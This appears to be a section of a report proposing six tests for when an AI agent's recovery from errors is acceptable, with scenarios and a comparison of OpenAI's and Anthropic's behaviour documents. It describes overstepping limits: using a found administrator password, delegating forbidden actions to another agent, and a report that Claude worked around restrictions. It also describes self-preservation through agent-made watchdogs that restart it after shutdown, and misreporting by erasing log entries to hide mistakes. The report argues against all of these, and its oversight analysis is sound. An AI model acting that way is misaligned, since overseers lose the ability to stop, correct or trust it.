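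The six tests below are new to this report and based on the arguments and incidents covered so far. They are not an established standard, and nobody has measured whether agents that follow them do less harm.

1. **Does the recovery restore the task, and not the agent's own operation?** An agent may reconnect to a database it needs. It should leave it to the harness or a person to restart it, extend its budget or renew its access.
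2. **Does it use only granted authority?** The authority has to cover this purpose. The token in the PocketOS case technically allowed the deletion, but its owner had created it for managing web domains.
3. **Is it easier to reverse than the error?** Restoring a file from a saved copy usually passes if the agent first saves the present version. Deleting a volume to fix a mismatched credential does not.
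4. **Does the agent report it and keep the evidence?** Someone should be able to find out what went wrong, what the agent did about it and what the state was before.
5. **Is the number of attempts limited?** The harness should set the limit, together with the other stopping triggers, because each failed repair can add an error of its own.
6. **Does it yield to a stop?** A person or the harness must be able to end the recovery at any point, including any part that the agent has delegated or scheduled.

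The tests can conflict, so some need to take priority. An agent should not go ahead with a recovery that fails the test of authority or the test of yielding to a stop. Those two protect people when the agent's diagnosis is wrong, and in that case the agent will usually believe that its recovery passes the others. The remaining tests leave more room for weighing harms and benefits.

### A harmful outage the agent could fix

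Suppose the wholesaler also supplies hospitals, and an agent monitors its order system. At 3 a.m., a faulty software update stops all orders, including urgent ones for medicines. The agent has permission only to read the system, but it has come across an administrator's password in a configuration file and could use it to restore the previous version within a minute. The person on call does not answer.

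Using the password would pass five of the tests. It would restore the task and be easy to reverse, and the agent could report it, try it only once and stop if told to. It would fail only the test of authority, and hospitals are waiting for medicines.

The agent should still not use the password. It should call the next person on the list, warn the hospitals if it has permission to contact them, and prepare the repair so that someone can approve it in seconds. A rule that allowed unauthorized action in emergencies would apply whenever an agent believed it was in one. Suppose that using an administrator's password saves $2,000 when the agent is right and costs $100,000 when it is wrong, because the password lets it change anything. The agent would have to be right more than 98% of the time for the rule to pay off.

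This policy will sometimes cause harm that the agent could have prevented, and in rare cases the harm could be serious. The wholesaler can avoid most of it by granting authority in advance. It could let the agent reverse the latest update once if orders have stopped for five minutes and nobody has responded, as long as the agent alerts the staff immediately. If a mistaken reversal costs only $5,000, the agent needs to be right just over 71% of the time. With this authority, the agent passes all six tests, because people have decided beforehand which emergencies it may handle and how.

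### Restarting after a crash and after a shutdown

Many systems use a small program called a watchdog, which restarts other programs when they stop running. The wholesaler wants this if the agent crashes at step 200. But if an employee shuts the agent down because it is sending wrong invoices, the watchdog detects only that the agent has stopped running. It may restart the agent within seconds, and the agent will resume working through its list of unsent invoices.

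The harness can tell a crash from a deliberate stop if the employee's stop order is recorded where the agent cannot change it. The watchdog restarts the agent only if that record contains no stop order. If the watchdog can't read the record, it should leave the agent off and alert someone, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than overriding a person. The agent should never set up its own watchdog, even to protect against crashes, because it would then be restarting itself in a way that the people in charge may not know about.

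Work that the agent started elsewhere also has to stop. If it has scheduled a job to retry failed emails every hour, or handed half the customers to a second agent, invoices will keep going out after the first agent shuts down. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, required an agent that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents respect stop-work requests. It also required every agreed scope of work to include a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Such a timer helps if a stop order fails to reach a forgotten job.

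Yielding to a stop can conflict with leaving things in a reversible state. An agent that stops mid-batch may leave half of the batch in each table. The person stopping it could have two commands, one that lets the agent finish or undo the current batch and one that stops it immediately. The agent must not delay an immediate stop to finish or undo the batch. The simple controller described earlier can clean up afterward, so nobody has to trust an agent they have just decided to stop.

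### Reversing a person's change

While the agent is preparing invoices, an employee changes the price of a pump from $400 to $40. The change looks like a typing error, but it could be for a clearance sale. The agent has permission to edit the price list, so it could change the price back.

Permission to edit the price list doesn't give the agent authority to overrule the people who use it, so it should not restore the pump's price itself. It should hold back the invoices that include the pump and ask the employee about the price. This limits the damage if the price is wrong, and it affects only the agent's own work. If the wholesaler had told the agent to restore any price outside an approved range, the agent would have the authority to make this change.

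A person may also have changed something to compensate for the agent's error, which makes an otherwise correct repair harmful. Suppose an item costs $120 including 20% tax. The agent adds tax again and charges $144. An employee notices the wrong total but doesn't know the cause, and lowers the listed price to $100 so that the agent's total comes to $120. The next day the agent discovers its mistake about column C and stops adding tax, so it now charges $100. Either correction alone would have fixed the total, but together they make it $20 too low. Before the agent repairs an old error, it should therefore check what others have changed since, and tell them what it is about to do.

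### Cleaning up its own log

Suppose the agent discovers that it has recorded 50 invoices as sent when they are still drafts. If it leaves the entries alone, a later step may skip those customers. If it deletes them, the record becomes accurate, but nobody can see that the agent made the mistake or how often it makes similar ones.

Accountants solve this problem by adding a correcting entry and leaving the original in place. The agent can do the same, and the harness can enforce it by letting the agent add log entries but not change or delete them. This keeps the evidence, but it also leaves wrong entries where the agent may read them, and models without a reasoning phase made more mistakes when their context contained earlier mistakes. To avoid this, the harness can give the agent a current list with the corrections applied and store the full history separately for people to inspect.

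Keeping evidence of an error can do harm. If an agent has copied a customer's bank details into a log that the whole company can read, the risk grows the longer the entry stays there, so preserving the evidence conflicts with repairing the error. The harness could hide the entry immediately and keep the original in a restricted place. A person could later decide whether to erase the original, and the log would still show that something had been removed, when and why. If an agent could erase entries without leaving this record, it could hide any error by claiming that the entry was private.

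### The two companies' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use these documents in training. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgment in situations that their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This is close to asking for both qualities that this section began with.

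| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General form | Five values, with rules and a ranking of whose instructions come first | Explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases |
| Oversight and shutdown | The model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown | Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, which generally comes before its other aims |
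| Disagreement | The model should raise it but leave the decision to people | Claude may object or decline to take part, but should not resist through deception or sabotage |

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and shows that the section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown is new. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) also lists this section among the main additions. The new version also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or achieving it indirectly. An agent that lacks permission to send invoices therefore may not ask a second agent to send them. Doing so would also fail the test of authority.

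Under OpenAI's rules, it is fairly clear that a model in the outage could not use the administrator's password on the grounds that it had concluded the hospitals needed it to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI also explains in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The October 2025 version of the rules explicitly allowed no exceptions to the agreed scope, even for actions that seemed to be in the user's best interest.

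Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Anthropic puts oversight first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. The same reasoning would count against using the password, since the agent might have misjudged the emergency. But Claude would have to recognize that an unauthorized repair undermines oversight, even when the repair is meant to help and nobody has told it to stop. A model trained to weigh reasons may handle an unforeseen case better than one that follows a rule, but it may also find a reason to make an exception.

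OpenAI's revision loosened a rule about irreversible actions. The October 2025 version told models to prefer easily reversible actions and to prepare for a crash or a stop-work request before taking an irreversible step, for example by backing up the data. Users could not override that section, but Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly switch off. He regrets the change, though Claude Opus judged that it made no practical difference. A user could presumably now tell an agent to skip the backups. Under a related rule that still applies to every user, models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test.

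Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Nine months after the constitution appeared, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions. According to Neely, the company responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until its monitoring is proven. This limit works whether or not Claude follows the constitution.
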